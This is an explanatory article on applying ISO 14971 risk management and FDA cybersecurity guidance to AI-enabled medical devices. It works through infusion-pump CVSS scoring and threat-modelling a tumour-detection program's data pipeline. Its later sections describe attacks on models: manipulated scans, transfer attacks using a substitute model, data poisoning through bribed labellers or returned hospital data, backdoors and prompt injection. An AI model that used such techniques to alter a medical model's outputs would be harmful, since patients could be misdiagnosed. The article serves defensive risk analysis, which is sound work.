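# When threats specific to AI call for more than standard medical device risk controls

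## How medical device risk assessment works and what AI adds

In medical device risk management, a manufacturer works out how a product could hurt people, estimates how likely and how serious each injury would be, reduces the risks that are too high, and keeps checking after the product goes on sale. Manufacturers and regulators around the world follow one standard for this, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2000. The 2019 text is the third edition, which ISO confirmed in March 2025. It applies to software as well as hardware and covers risks from radiation and moving parts to data and systems security.

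An AI-enabled device is a medical device with at least one function that depends on a trained model, which is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. One example is a program that marks suspected tumours on a scan. An AI-enabled device can fail in all the ways other devices fail, but people can also attack or misuse it through its inputs, training data or instructions. The manufacturer then has to decide whether existing safety and security measures are enough against such a threat, starting from the ordinary ISO 14971 assessment.

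In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, who convened the group that revised the standard, divides the process into six steps: planning, risk assessment, risk control, evaluation of the overall remaining risk, review before sale, and collection of information during and after production. Most of the reasoning about attacks happens in the assessment and control steps.

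### From hazard to harm

ISO defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A powerful drug in a locked cupboard is a hazard, but it harms no one until someone is exposed to it. ISO uses the term "hazardous situation" for a circumstance in which someone or something is exposed to a hazard. The manufacturer has to trace every sequence of events that it can reasonably foresee leading from a hazard to a hazardous situation.

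An infusion pump, which pushes fluid into a patient at a controlled rate, is a good example without AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in its 2014 guidance on these pumps that alarm failure is among the problems hospitals and manufacturers report most often. Suppose the pump is delivering a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure from falling.

| Link in the chain | In the pump example |
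|---|---|
| Hazard | Under-delivery of a drug that the patient needs continuously |
| Sequence of events | The tube kinks, the flow stops, and the alarm stays silent because its sensor has failed |
| Hazardous situation | The patient depends on a pump that is delivering nothing, and no nurse knows |
| Harm | Blood pressure collapses and organs suffer damage |

A sensor fault is only one reason an alarm may be missed. FDA's tables of pump hazards also list a dead speaker, a wrongly set alarm priority and a wrong alarm threshold. An alarm that sounds can still be missed because background noise drowns it out, staff who have heard too many needless alarms ignore it, or a user has muffled the speaker, on purpose or by accident. Muffling the speaker is reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour.

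One kinked tube can also cause more than one kind of injury. If the pump is only supplying fluid to a patient who can drink, the harm may be trivial. If pressure builds behind the kink and the tube then comes free, the patient may get a sudden extra dose, which is the opposite hazard. Van Vroonhoven insists that manufacturers assess such situations as separate risks and look beyond the worst case, because a milder injury that happens far more often can be the larger risk.

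### Severity and the two probabilities

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Manufacturers usually grade both on short scales. Van Vroonhoven's example has four levels of severity, from minor to fatal, and five of probability, from improbable to frequent. Together, the two scales form a grid with a zone of negligible risk, a zone of unacceptable risk, and a band between them where the manufacturer should look for further reductions.

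ISO requires each manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, which determine where those zones begin. The manufacturer chooses the levels, subject to local law, which can require reducing risk as far as possible. Two competent manufacturers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same risk. Top management writes the policy behind the criteria, and the manufacturer records the criteria in the plan at the start so that nobody can adjust them to fit an awkward result.

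The probability of harm often splits usefully into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation, once it has occurred, leads to harm:

P = P1 × P2

In an invented example, a blocked line and a silent alarm coincide once in 100,000 infusions, so P1 is 0.00001. One in 20 patients in that situation is harmed before anyone notices, so P2 is 0.05. The probability of harm is then 0.0000005, or one in two million infusions. Engineers can estimate P1 from component tests and complaint records. P2 is a clinical question because it depends on the drug, the patient and how often a nurse walks past. Splitting the probability also shows what a control would do. A second pressure sensor lowers P1, while an hourly check of the line lowers P2. ISO 14971 does not require this split, though van Vroonhoven considers it helpful.

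Sometimes nobody has a sound basis for estimating a risk's probability. The general guidance on applying ISO 14971, a technical report from ISO (2020), has separate headings for risks whose probability cannot be estimated and for hazardous situations that arise from security vulnerabilities, as well as an annex on security. So the people who maintain the standard recognized this difficulty before trained models made it more pressing.

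### Controls and what remains after them

When a risk is too high, ISO 14971 ranks the possible remedies. The best is a design that removes the hazardous situation. If that is impossible, the maker adds protective measures to the device or its manufacturing process. Information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and training, comes last, presumably because it works only if people read and act on it.

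For the pump, tubing that cannot kink would be inherently safe design. The pressure sensor and alarm are protective measures, a category in which van Vroonhoven explicitly includes alarms. A line in the manual that tells staff not to cover the speaker is information for safety. Because the alarm is a permanent part of the pump, its maker need not estimate how dangerous the pump would be without it, which van Vroonhoven discourages as useless.

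The manufacturer has to verify that each control is in place and works, and then check whether it creates new risks. For example, lowering an alarm's pressure threshold detects blockages sooner but also produces more false alarms. FDA lists nuisance alarms among the reasons that users miss real ones, so the change can increase risk in practice.

The manufacturer judges the remaining risk, called the residual risk, against the same criteria. If it is still too high and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may carry out a benefit-risk analysis, which weighs the risk against the device's benefits. For example, a small remaining chance that an alarm will fail to sound may be tolerable in a pump that keeps intensive-care patients alive. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer can change the design or narrow the intended use, perhaps by excluding home use, but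 must abandon the product if neither solves the problem.

Individually acceptable risks can still add up to an unacceptable device, so ISO 14971 calls for judging all of them together. Van Vroonhoven gives the example of a single control that protects against two independent risks. If the same speaker sounds the alarm for both a blocked line and air in the line, both protections are lost if it fails.

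After launch, the manufacturer has to actively gather information and reopen the risk assessment when the facts change. Infusion pumps show why. FDA found that manufacturers had reported the cause of some pump problems as "unknown", and that later analysis traced many of these problems to design faults the manufacturers could have corrected during development.

### What a trained model changes

If the pump maker replaces the fixed pressure threshold with a model trained on recorded pressure traces from blocked and clear lines, the model's failure to detect a blockage takes the place of the failed sensor in the table. The rest of the chain stays the same, including the danger to the patient.

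Faults are harder to find in the trained version. An engineer can read a fixed threshold in the code and a tester can check it, but training adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples, and nobody can tell from those numbers which traces the model will miss. The fault may lie in the data even when the code is flawless. *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (British Standards Institution, 2023) describes a well-known case in which an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow, because the wolf photographs often had snow in the background. Reviewing the program line by line would not have revealed the problem.

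A fault in an AI model also affects every site that runs it, and BSI warns of errors amplified into large-scale harm. Ordinary software has the same property, since a wrong alarm threshold affects every pump running that version. A risk chart that records only the probability of failure per pump doesn't distinguish a shared fault from independent ones. Suppose a hospital system owns 10,000 pumps, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of losing its alarm in a given year. On average, one pump fails each year, and a technician replaces it. Now suppose instead that a single shared fault, with the same yearly probability, would silence every alarm. The average is still one pump a year, but in nearly every year no alarms fail, and in a rare year all 10,000 fail at once.

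A device's autonomy also affects P2. If a clinician reviews every output before anything happens to the patient, the clinician may catch the error, which keeps P2 low. A device that acts on its own output lacks that protection.

P1 and P2 are fairly easy to interpret for a model that sorts patients into categories. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* treats a false negative, such as a cancer that a screening test misses, as a hazardous situation rather than a harm, because the outcome depends on how the disease develops. Suppose one person in 100 has the cancer and the model misses 5% of cases. P1 is then 0.0005 per person screened. If a fifth of the missed patients are worse off for the delay, P2 is 0.2 and the probability of harm is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The miss rate comes from running the model on test data, which have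 to resemble data from the patients it will be used on.

That last condition is where attacks cause trouble. Four kinds of threat matter here:

- A manipulated input is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output, for instance a scan with changes too faint for a radiologist to notice.
- Data poisoning means putting false or altered examples into the training data to change what the model learns.
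- Prompt injection is text or an image that enters a generative model (one that produces text or images) as material to process, but acts on the model as an instruction.
- Model misuse is use of a model for a task, a patient group or a purpose that its maker did not intend, whether by mistake or by choice.

All four fit the ISO chain as new ways for a sequence of events to begin, and they lead to familiar harms, such as a missed tumour or a wrong dose. But they make the estimate of P1 unreliable. A 5% miss rate on ordinary scans from ordinary patients doesn't apply to scans that someone has chosen to make the model fail, and it doesn't measure how often someone will try this.

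The scope of ISO 14971 explicitly includes security. Van Vroonhoven writes that sabotage can fall outside risk management because no reasonable means would foresee it, but adds that this is not a fixed rule, since a manufacturer can reasonably foresee breaches by hackers. By 2014, FDA was telling pump makers to consider intentional security breaches as a source of hazards. Pohjosaho, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety*, nevertheless argue that the standard implicitly assumes that causes are not malicious and that people can estimate probabilities. Their objection is also valid, but it concerns how the standard calculates risk, not whether it covers attacks. Security specialists avoid the problem by rating exploitability, or how readily an attacker could use a weakness, instead of probability.

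Risk controls also fall into two groups, conventional and AI-specific. A conventional control is a safety or security measure that a maker would use even if the device had no model in it, such as access control, signed software updates or review by a clinician. An AI-specific control is aimed at the model or its data. Examples include checks on where training data came from, limits on what a generative model may do, and adversarial training, which adds manipulated inputs to the training set so that the model learns to withstand them.

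Signed updates are a conventional control that protects an AI model just as well as it protects any other file. The device accepts new software only if it carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, so an outsider cannot replace the model with a tampered one. Signing does not help if the manufacturer trained the model on poisoned data before signing it.

### The supplements for machine learning

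Standards bodies have produced two sets of guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, the branch of AI in which a model learns from data. BSI and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, jointly developed the earlier one. AAMI's version is *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), numbered TIR34971, and BSI released the shared text in Britain on 31 May 2023 as BS/AAMI 34971. In *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023), an article published the same day, BSI said it had always hoped the text would become the basis for international guidance.

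The text was written because manufacturers can only manage risks they know about, and they usually learn about them from experience with similar products, which is scarce for AI. It follows ISO 14971 clause by clause without changing its process, and concentrates on risks that are "elevated with or unique to" machine learning. Its longest clause, about six of the fifteen pages before the annexes, helps manufacturers identify the device characteristics that affect safety. An annex provides tables, matching those in ISO 14971, of hazards, of events and circumstances, and of whole chains from hazard to harm with possible controls. The text's list of concerns includes cyber and information security, data management, bias and the training of the algorithm.

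The international successor is ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification that ISO (2026) published on 17 June 2026. ISO (2025) put a final draft to the vote in August 2025, and a second final draft followed in February 2026. The February draft from ISO (2026) again states that it offers no new process and adds nothing to the requirements of ISO 14971. It also says the team doing the work should include people who understand machine learning, people who know the clinical workflow, and people who know enough about information technology to choose security controls for networked devices.

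The published specification goes further than its predecessor in several places. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a certification and consulting organisation, rates a table of 15 worked chains from hazard to harm as the specification's most useful part. The specification also includes a catalogue of questions for finding hazards and a scale of six levels of autonomy, and it covers retraining separately from models that continue learning in use. NSF's main criticism is that the specification identifies concerns but rarely indicates how much to worry about them or how to measure them. For example, it mentions thresholds for detecting drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, but gives no method for setting them.

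The table includes little about attacks, judging by NSF's account of it. Its topics are data quality, overfitting (a model that fits its training examples too closely to work on new ones), bias, data storage, overtrust, model issues, functionality and diagnostic information. Almost all of these can go wrong without an attacker. The emphasis was deliberate. In an interview about the coming specification in *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage* (Schmitt, 2024), van Vroonhoven talked mostly about bias, such as a model trained only on male patients whose predictions for women may be wrong. Checking who is represented in the data will show that women are missing, but it will probably not catch a few deliberately mislabelled scans, because they don't change the proportions of men and women or old and young.

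The ISO (2026) specification excludes devices that use large language models, the generative models behind chatbots, or any other generative AI. The August 2025 draft had no such exclusion in its scope. NSF calls the boundary leaky because these models also learn from training data and so meet the specification's own definition of machine learning. A manufacturer that uses a language model only to sort reports into categories will have to decide whether the exclusion applies and defend that decision. The 2023 text offers little help. Pat Baird, who worked on both documents, told Schmitt that generative AI "really wasn't around so much" when it was written. The newer guidance therefore leaves out the very devices that prompt injection threatens.

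A manufacturer can follow ISO 14971 and its supplements fully, list a manipulated scan or a poisoned dataset as a possible cause of harm, and rate the severity correctly, yet still have no defensible figure for P1, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs. The risk file will also list access control, signed updates and a radiologist who reads every scan. When are those controls enough, and when does the attack also call for a control on the model or its data?

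## Judging deliberate attacks by exploitability instead of probability

A hospital can estimate how many pump sensors will fail next year from how many failed last year, because sensors wear out in much the same way every year. Attackers, however, adapt to what defenders do. If a manufacturer closes one route, they look for another, and they can wait for a holiday weekend or pick the hospital with the oldest software. Ten years without an attack may only mean that nobody had found the weakness or had a reason to use it. Once somebody shares a program that exploits it, attacks can go from none to thousands within days.

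The historical record is also a poor sample. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision*, an evaluation of a scoring tool for medical devices, counts the device vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could use) in US government advisories at about one a month from October 2013 to late December 2016, then about four a month until March 2019. The jump came just after FDA published guidance on handling such flaws, and the number of companies in the advisories rose from six to 24. More manufacturers had started to report, so the jump probably doesn't mean that devices had become four times weaker.

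### Worst case, or a reason why not

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 3 February, recommends that manufacturers carry out both the safety risk assessment of ISO 14971 and a separate security risk assessment, which covers deliberate or accidental compromise of the device. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) notes that the core expectations are the same as in the 2025 version.

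FDA separates security risk assessment from safety risk assessment partly because they cover different harms, since a security team may also worry about business losses that never affect a patient. The larger reason is that FDA believes nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling, so the security assessment rates exploitability instead. FDA says security failures are hard to predict because they can be intentional or unintentional. That argument is weak on its own, because engineers routinely estimate the probability of unintentional failures. A better argument is that attackers can choose whether and how to attack.

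Manufacturers can rate exploitability without predicting whether anyone will attack. Before sale, the rating still rests on assumptions because nobody has attacked the device yet. FDA says a manufacturer can either assume the worst case and add controls to match, or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life and explain how it controls the risk. A pump maker will struggle to justify a lower rating by pointing to hospital firewalls, since FDA also recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay its traffic.

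FDA is stricter about weaknesses the manufacturer knows about. If the design does not fully fix one, FDA wants the manufacturer to assess it as a reasonably foreseeable risk and consider further controls. The manufacturer may instead transfer the risk to the user, but only after telling the user everything relevant. The device should not contain any flaw listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, because attackers already use those flaws.

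### The 2016 matrix

FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) deals with flaws that turn up after a device goes on sale, and it shows how to combine exploitability with harm. The manufacturer places each flaw on a grid. Exploitability runs up the vertical axis, and the horizontal axis has five levels of harm to the patient:

| Severity | FDA's description, in brief |
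|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no professional treatment |
| Serious | Injury that needs professional treatment |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

FDA wants each risk classified as either controlled or uncontrolled, even when a flaw falls near the boundary. A risk is controlled if the residual risk of patient harm is acceptable.

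Two of FDA's examples show how the axes work. In one, a researcher publishes working attack code for an old flaw in a chemistry analyser's database. The flaw is easy to exploit, but an intruder can only read patient records, not change them. FDA does not count loss of privacy as patient harm, so it treats the risk as controlled. In the other, a device has an unused communication port left open. An attacker could do damage by loading new firmware, but the design blocks remote downloads, so the attacker would need physical access to the device. FDA treats this risk as controlled too, because the flaw is harder to exploit.

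A manufacturer must act quickly on an uncontrolled risk and normally report it to FDA. According to Mondaq's *FDA's Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting duty if there have been no serious adverse effects and the manufacturer gives customers interim controls within 30 days, provides a fix within 60, and belongs to an organisation that shares information on threats.

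The 2016 guidance also accepts the older practice of setting an unknown probability to one. In ISO 14971 notation, P1 becomes 1, so the probability of harm equals P2. This is cautious, but it makes an attack that takes an afternoon look as likely as one that requires a laboratory, and the manufacturer cannot tell which to deal with first. FDA prefers a scoring system that can distinguish them.

### Scoring an ordinary flaw

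FDA's example system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. An analyst answers multiple-choice questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) calls CVSS the de facto standard for severity.

CVSS came from office computing and has no questions about patients. *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019) therefore breaks each choice down into questions about a device in a hospital. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, developed the rubric under contract to FDA. If the analyst doesn't know an answer, the rubric uses the worst one. The analyst must also ignore how hard the flaw was to find and assume that the attacker knows the code, the file formats and any built-in passwords. If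 an answer suggests a danger to patients, a flag prompts the analyst to consider a separate safety analysis.

The infusion pump downloads its drug library, the file of permitted drugs and dose limits, over the hospital network. Suppose it accepts a library from any computer on that network without checking for the manufacturer's signature. An attacker could replace the file but could not read anything.

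| CVSS question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: from how far away can the attacker act? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity: does the attack need special circumstances? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required: does the attacker need an account? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction: must somebody else do something? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope: does the attack reach components under another authority? | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
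| Confidentiality: what can the attacker read? | None | 0 |
| Integrity: what can the attacker change? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability: what can the attacker block? | High | 0.56 |

Integrity is High because the attacker can change dose limits, and availability is High because an empty library could stop nurses from starting treatment. Version 3.0 of CVSS, the one FDA names, gives:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

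Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)) = 5.18

The sum is 9.07, which CVSS rounds up to 9.1. Scores of 9.0 or higher are Critical. The other axis of FDA's grid is severity. Coley and Chase point out that if an attacker changes the dose limits, a simple typing error can cause an overdose with no warning. An overdose can kill, so the severity is catastrophic and the risk is uncontrolled. An ordinary remedy is enough here, which is for the pump to refuse any library without a valid signature.

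If the pump instead asks a clinician to accept each new library, user interaction becomes Required (0.62) and the score falls to 8.1, which is High. Coley and Chase use almost exactly this case to illustrate user interaction. But they also list accepting a library change without checking it as an unpredictable user error, and relying on such errors makes attack complexity High (0.44). With both changes the score is 6.8, or Medium, so the same pump has two defensible scores in different bands. Coley and Chase's rule is to choose the worst case when a question is in doubt, which favours 8.1.

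Disagreements like this are common. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models score bug reports, describes a case in which reading one metric differently changes the score by up to 1.4 points. FDA reports that when the MITRE team compared two official US scorers of medical device flaws, only about 37% of their sets of answers were identical, and about 40% differed in two or more places. The scorers disagreed most about confidentiality, integrity and availability.

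The rubric seems to help teams score flaws consistently. In trials with four manufacturers, two teams at the same company independently scored the same flaw on three occasions. Each time, they differed by one answer but landed in the same band. Three comparisons are very few, though, and teams who know the same product should agree more closely than two outside agencies would. FDA accepted the rubric only for urgent disclosures about devices already on sale, so a manufacturer who uses it before sale is going beyond the evidence.

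Another drawback of using the whole score for FDA's vertical axis is that more than half of the 9.1 comes from impact, although the grid already has an axis for harm. FDA still lists the three impact questions among its factors for assessing exploitability. A flaw that does nothing but expose patient records to anyone on the network scores 7.5 and so looks highly exploitable, partly because of a privacy loss that the guidance excludes from patient harm. A manufacturer could avoid this by using only the exploitability part of the score, which is at its maximum of 3.89 for the drug library. FDA does advise manufacturers to think carefully about how they weight the factors.

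### Moving a finding into the safety file

The security team now has a score, but the decision about patient risk belongs in the ISO 14971 file. Two AAMI documents cover how to carry security findings into that file. TIR57, a technical report, describes security risk management for medical devices and how it should link to the safety process in both directions. ANSI/AAMI SW96, a standard, sets requirements for managing security risks over the device's whole life, using the ISO 14971 framework.

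For the pump, the security team tells the safety team that someone on the network can change the dose limits. The safety team adds this as a new sequence of events leading to over-delivery of a drug, a hazard already in the file. They rate the severity and use exploitability in place of P1. They can still estimate P2, because once the limits are wrong, the chance of harm depends on how often nurses mistype a dose and how soon someone notices.

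Security controls can also create safety risks. A password screen would keep intruders out of the pump, but it could delay a nurse in an emergency, so the safety team has to check it. FDA wants manufacturers to ensure that controls for security risks don't create safety risks, or vice versa. It also asks them to describe in the application to sell the device how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment.

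No formula converts a CVSS score, such as 9.1, into a probability. FDA reminds users that these numbers come from ranked categories and are qualitative. A manufacturer can put Critical findings in the top row of its risk chart, but it has no basis for assigning them a probability such as one in 1,000.

### Where the questions fit a trained model badly

The drug-library flaw is a missing check, which programmers can fix by adding the check and sending out an update. By contrast, an attacker who slightly alters a scan can make a program that marks suspected tumours miss one, even though no line of the program's code is wrong.

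In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, published a note on neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual way of fitting a model to its examples. Anyone who can influence the inputs to such a model can force it to misclassify them, and the note treats this as a vulnerability in the training algorithm. Every field in the note's table of CVSS metrics is blank, so the base score of 0 means that nobody scored the vulnerability.

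The altered scan is awkward to score because attack complexity can only be Low or High, while CERT/CC puts the effort at anything from seconds to weeks of ordinary computer time, depending largely on what the attacker knows about the model. Coley and Chase assume an all-knowing attacker, which removes that difference. The assumption suits a built-in password, which is the same in every pump and only has to leak once, but it gives no credit for keeping a model's internals secret. Perhaps that is fair, since attackers can also build manipulated inputs against a substitute model of their own and use them on the real one, as *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes.

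The user interaction metric, by contrast, makes the attack look harder than it is. A technician has to send the scan and a radiologist has to open it, so the literal answer is Required, which lowers the score. But staff do this with every scan, so the attacker doesn't need to trick anyone. The privileges required metric is hardly relevant to data poisoning, because someone who plants false examples in a public dataset acts before the device exists and never logs in to it.

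The impact questions largely leave out scale. Coley and Chase ask how many patients are affected only when the problem is a privacy breach, with 500 as the example threshold, and they note that altered data has no clear equivalent. One manipulated scan in one hospital can therefore get the same High rating as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) in every copy of the program.

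The remediation question lets an analyst reduce the score when a fix exists. The choices are an official fix, a temporary fix, a workaround or no fix. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee protection, together with ordinary layers of defence around the model. Adversarial training, which here means retraining the model on manipulated scans, doesn't fit any of the four choices well. It reduces the weakness without removing it, and it changes the model's behaviour somewhat, so the manufacturer has to test the model again on ordinary patients.

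NVIDIA, whose chips run many of these models, disagrees with the diagnosis. It argues that the model only applies what it learned, and that the fault lies in an application that fails to detect or limit hostile inputs. If so, CVSS can score the fault as an ordinary missing check. But hostile inputs are difficult to detect, and CERT/CC warns that defences which only pre-process the data fail against an attacker who knows about them. Checking that the scan arrived unaltered from the scanner is more promising, and is a conventional control.

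The dispute matters less to a device manufacturer than to a chip company, because the manufacturer sells the model and the application together. The weakness has been public since 2020, so it is hard to see how the maker of an image classifier could call it unforeseeable.

A wider test also suggests that CVSS is a poor fit for attacks on AI. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* applied CVSS and other scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, and the scores barely varied between types. Because the attacks ranged from stealing a model to poisoning its training data, the scoring questions probably miss what distinguishes them. Several groups want new scores. *CORTEX* (2025) collects criticisms of CVSS for systems whose behaviour drifts over time, and the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*,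 from the software security foundation OWASP, adapts such scoring to AI. Better questions would help, but the answers would still depend on an analyst's judgement.

### The dispute over likelihood

In 2016, FDA said that the probability of an exploit was very difficult to estimate in many cases. Ten years later, it goes further and says that quantifying this probability from historical data or modelling is not possible.

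Many security specialists still estimate the likelihood of attacks. MPO, a trade magazine for device manufacturers, lists more than a dozen scoring methods, including two that rate likelihood. One is from the US standards institute NIST, and the other, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. Nobody can predict what one attacker will do, but thousands of attackers trying thousands of flaws produce patterns, just as insurers can estimate burglary rates without predicting any one burglary. A hospital with hundreds of unpatched flaws also needs some way to choose between them. Even a manufacturer that gives no number is judging that an attack will be rare when it calls the attack difficult and accepts the risk.

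EPSS estimates the chance that a published flaw will be exploited in the next month, but a manufacturer seeking approval has to consider the whole life of a device it hasn't yet sold. Data on attacks against models is even more limited. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* examined about 128,000 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws. About 1.57% concerned AI, and two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software around the model. Only about 0.52% of all entries, fewer than 700, involved the kind of attack that can make a model misread a scan.

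FDA is right about P1 for a new device over many years, which is the figure that matters before sale. Its critics have a good case once the device is on the market and someone has to choose which of 50 published flaws to patch this week. MPO says the people who complain about any given scoring method "are all correct", because each wants the score for a different purpose.

### AI tools and a rating that has to last

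FDA expects a vulnerability to become easier to exploit as the device ages. If a hired tester can break in today, attackers will probably find it easier later, partly because of AI tools. According to *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, recent language models can help analysts by classifying vulnerabilities, explaining flaws and suggesting repairs. An explanation of a flaw is just as useful to attackers, and a suggested repair shows them where the flaw is.

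*Narratives Mislead* describes an odder case, in which a leading model read a bug report, connected the bug to an account takeover that the reporter had never claimed, and scored it 6.1. When the researchers separated the reporter's claims from the observed effects, the same model gave 4.2, closer to the official rating. The first answer was a mistake for a defender, but an attacker loses little by trying such an idea and moving on if it fails. Both studies are about rating flaws, not breaking into devices, but they show software doing work that used to take a specialist.

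Suppose a manufacturer rates the pump in 2026 and hospitals keep it until 2036. The drug library's score of 9.1 doesn't change, because the rubric already assumes an attacker with full knowledge and any automated tool that exists. Scores that someone lowered because attackers lack skill or time may become outdated. CVSS allows a lower score while nobody has written code to exploit a flaw, which would reduce the 9.1 to 8.3, from Critical to High. That reduction no longer applies once the code exists, and AI tools can make that happen sooner. A High rating for attack complexity may not last either if it depends on a long series of steps that each rarely work, since a program can repeat them many times.

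Reasons for a lower rating last longer when they are based on limited access. If an attacker could load a drug library only by plugging something into the pump, the score would be 6.1, and the attacker would still need physical access to the pump in 2036, however good the software had become. A manufacturer that wants a lower rating for its tumour-marking program should look for similar reasons, such as strict limits on who can change a scan before it reaches the program or add examples to the training data. Keeping the model secret is a poor reason, because an attacker can work around it with a substitute model.

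## Threat modelling for an AI-enabled device

Manufacturers have to identify a weakness before they can rate it, and they usually do this through threat modelling. A team describes the device, works out what an attacker could do to each part, and records who could attack, by what route and with what effect. FDA refers manufacturers to the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), a teaching guide that MITRE wrote with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership between industry and government. The guide grew out of training camps for device makers and covers four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough.

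The guide's main example is a fictional ankle monitor that sends readings to a cloud service, where an algorithm estimates the wearer's risk of stroke. The threats to the monitor itself include a fake phone app that steals readings, false readings, and deliberate draining of the battery. All of them would apply equally if the algorithm were a fixed formula. Espinosa complains in *AAMI CR515:2025* that the threat models in some real applications to FDA would likewise be just as valid if the device had no AI model. Espinosa runs a consultancy that sells help with such applications, but the complaint is easy to check by looking for the training data on the threat model's diagram, because threats to the data will not be listed if it was left off.

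### Drawing the device

Threat modellers usually start with a data flow diagram. It shows processes (software that acts on data), data stores, external entities (people or systems outside the manufacturer's control), and the data flows between them. They then draw trust boundaries wherever data passes between areas with different privileges, for example from a hospital's network into the manufacturer's.

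A program that marks suspected tumours on scans is a typical AI-enabled device. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices with machine learning by December 2024, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

Suppose partner hospitals remove patients' names from old scans and export the scans to the program's manufacturer. Contract radiologists outline the tumours. Engineers combine scans and outlines into a training set, fit a model to it, and test the model on scans they held back. The manufacturer signs the finished file and sends it to customers. At each customer hospital, the scanner sends new scans to the image archive, the archive forwards a copy to the program, and the program returns its marks for the radiologist to see. Some hospitals also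 return scans and corrections, which the manufacturer uses to train the next version.

| Point in the flow | Asset | Who can touch it | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Old scans and patient details | Staff at partner hospitals, and anyone who has broken into their systems | Add, remove or alter scans |
| Labelling | Outlines of tumours | Contract radiologists and the supplier of the labelling software | Mark a tumour as healthy tissue |
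| Training | Training set, training code, any ready-made model the engineers start from | Engineers, the cloud provider, authors of open-source libraries | Edit the data after the checks, or hide something in the code or starting model |
| Release | Finished model and signing key | Release engineers, or a thief with the key | Replace the model, or raise the score a spot needs before the program marks it |
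| Hospital use | New scans and the marks on them | Technicians, archive administrators, intruders on the network | Alter a scan before the program reads it, or delete marks afterwards |
| Updating | Returned scans and corrections | Every hospital that returns data | Teach the next version to make mistakes |

A diagram of only the installed product would leave out the collection, labelling and training rows. That would be hard to defend, because FDA wants the threat model to cover the supply chain, manufacturing, deployment, connections with other devices, maintenance and decommissioning. Decommissioning matters too, because a hospital might sell an old workstation with the model still on its disk.

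The collection and labelling rows involve more people than most manufacturers are used to watching. Pat Baird, who co-chaired the AI committee at AAMI when work on its guidance began, said that people from several organisations handle the data before it reaches a product. Labellers belong outside the trust boundary around training. Teams commonly examine flows across a boundary first and assume that everything inside is safe, so if one boundary encloses both labelling and training, they may never consider the threat of a bribed labeller.

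Much of the danger in a hospital comes from equipment that the device's manufacturer neither makes nor controls. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 devices and judged 11 of them open to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds crafted data to the model through something connected to it. They judged that an attacker could reach MammoScreen, which looks for breast cancer, through the image archive's server, and IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, through a retinal camera that comes with a Windows 7 computer. They relied on published flaws in the connected equipment and published attacks on similar models, and for several devices they had to guess what kind of model was inside. The study therefore identifies a plausible route for an attack on 11 devices but does not show that anyone had broken into them.

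### STRIDE and an AI catalogue on the same training set

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else, such as logging on as another nurse.
- Tampering is changing something without permission.
- Repudiation is disputing an action, for example by denying that a patient received a prescribed treatment.
- Information disclosure is exposing data to people who should not see it.
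- Denial of service is stopping legitimate users from using the system.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers that the system should not have granted.

MITRE and MDIC give a table showing which kinds of threat apply to each part of a diagram. A process can face all six kinds. A data store can face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and some organisations add repudiation.

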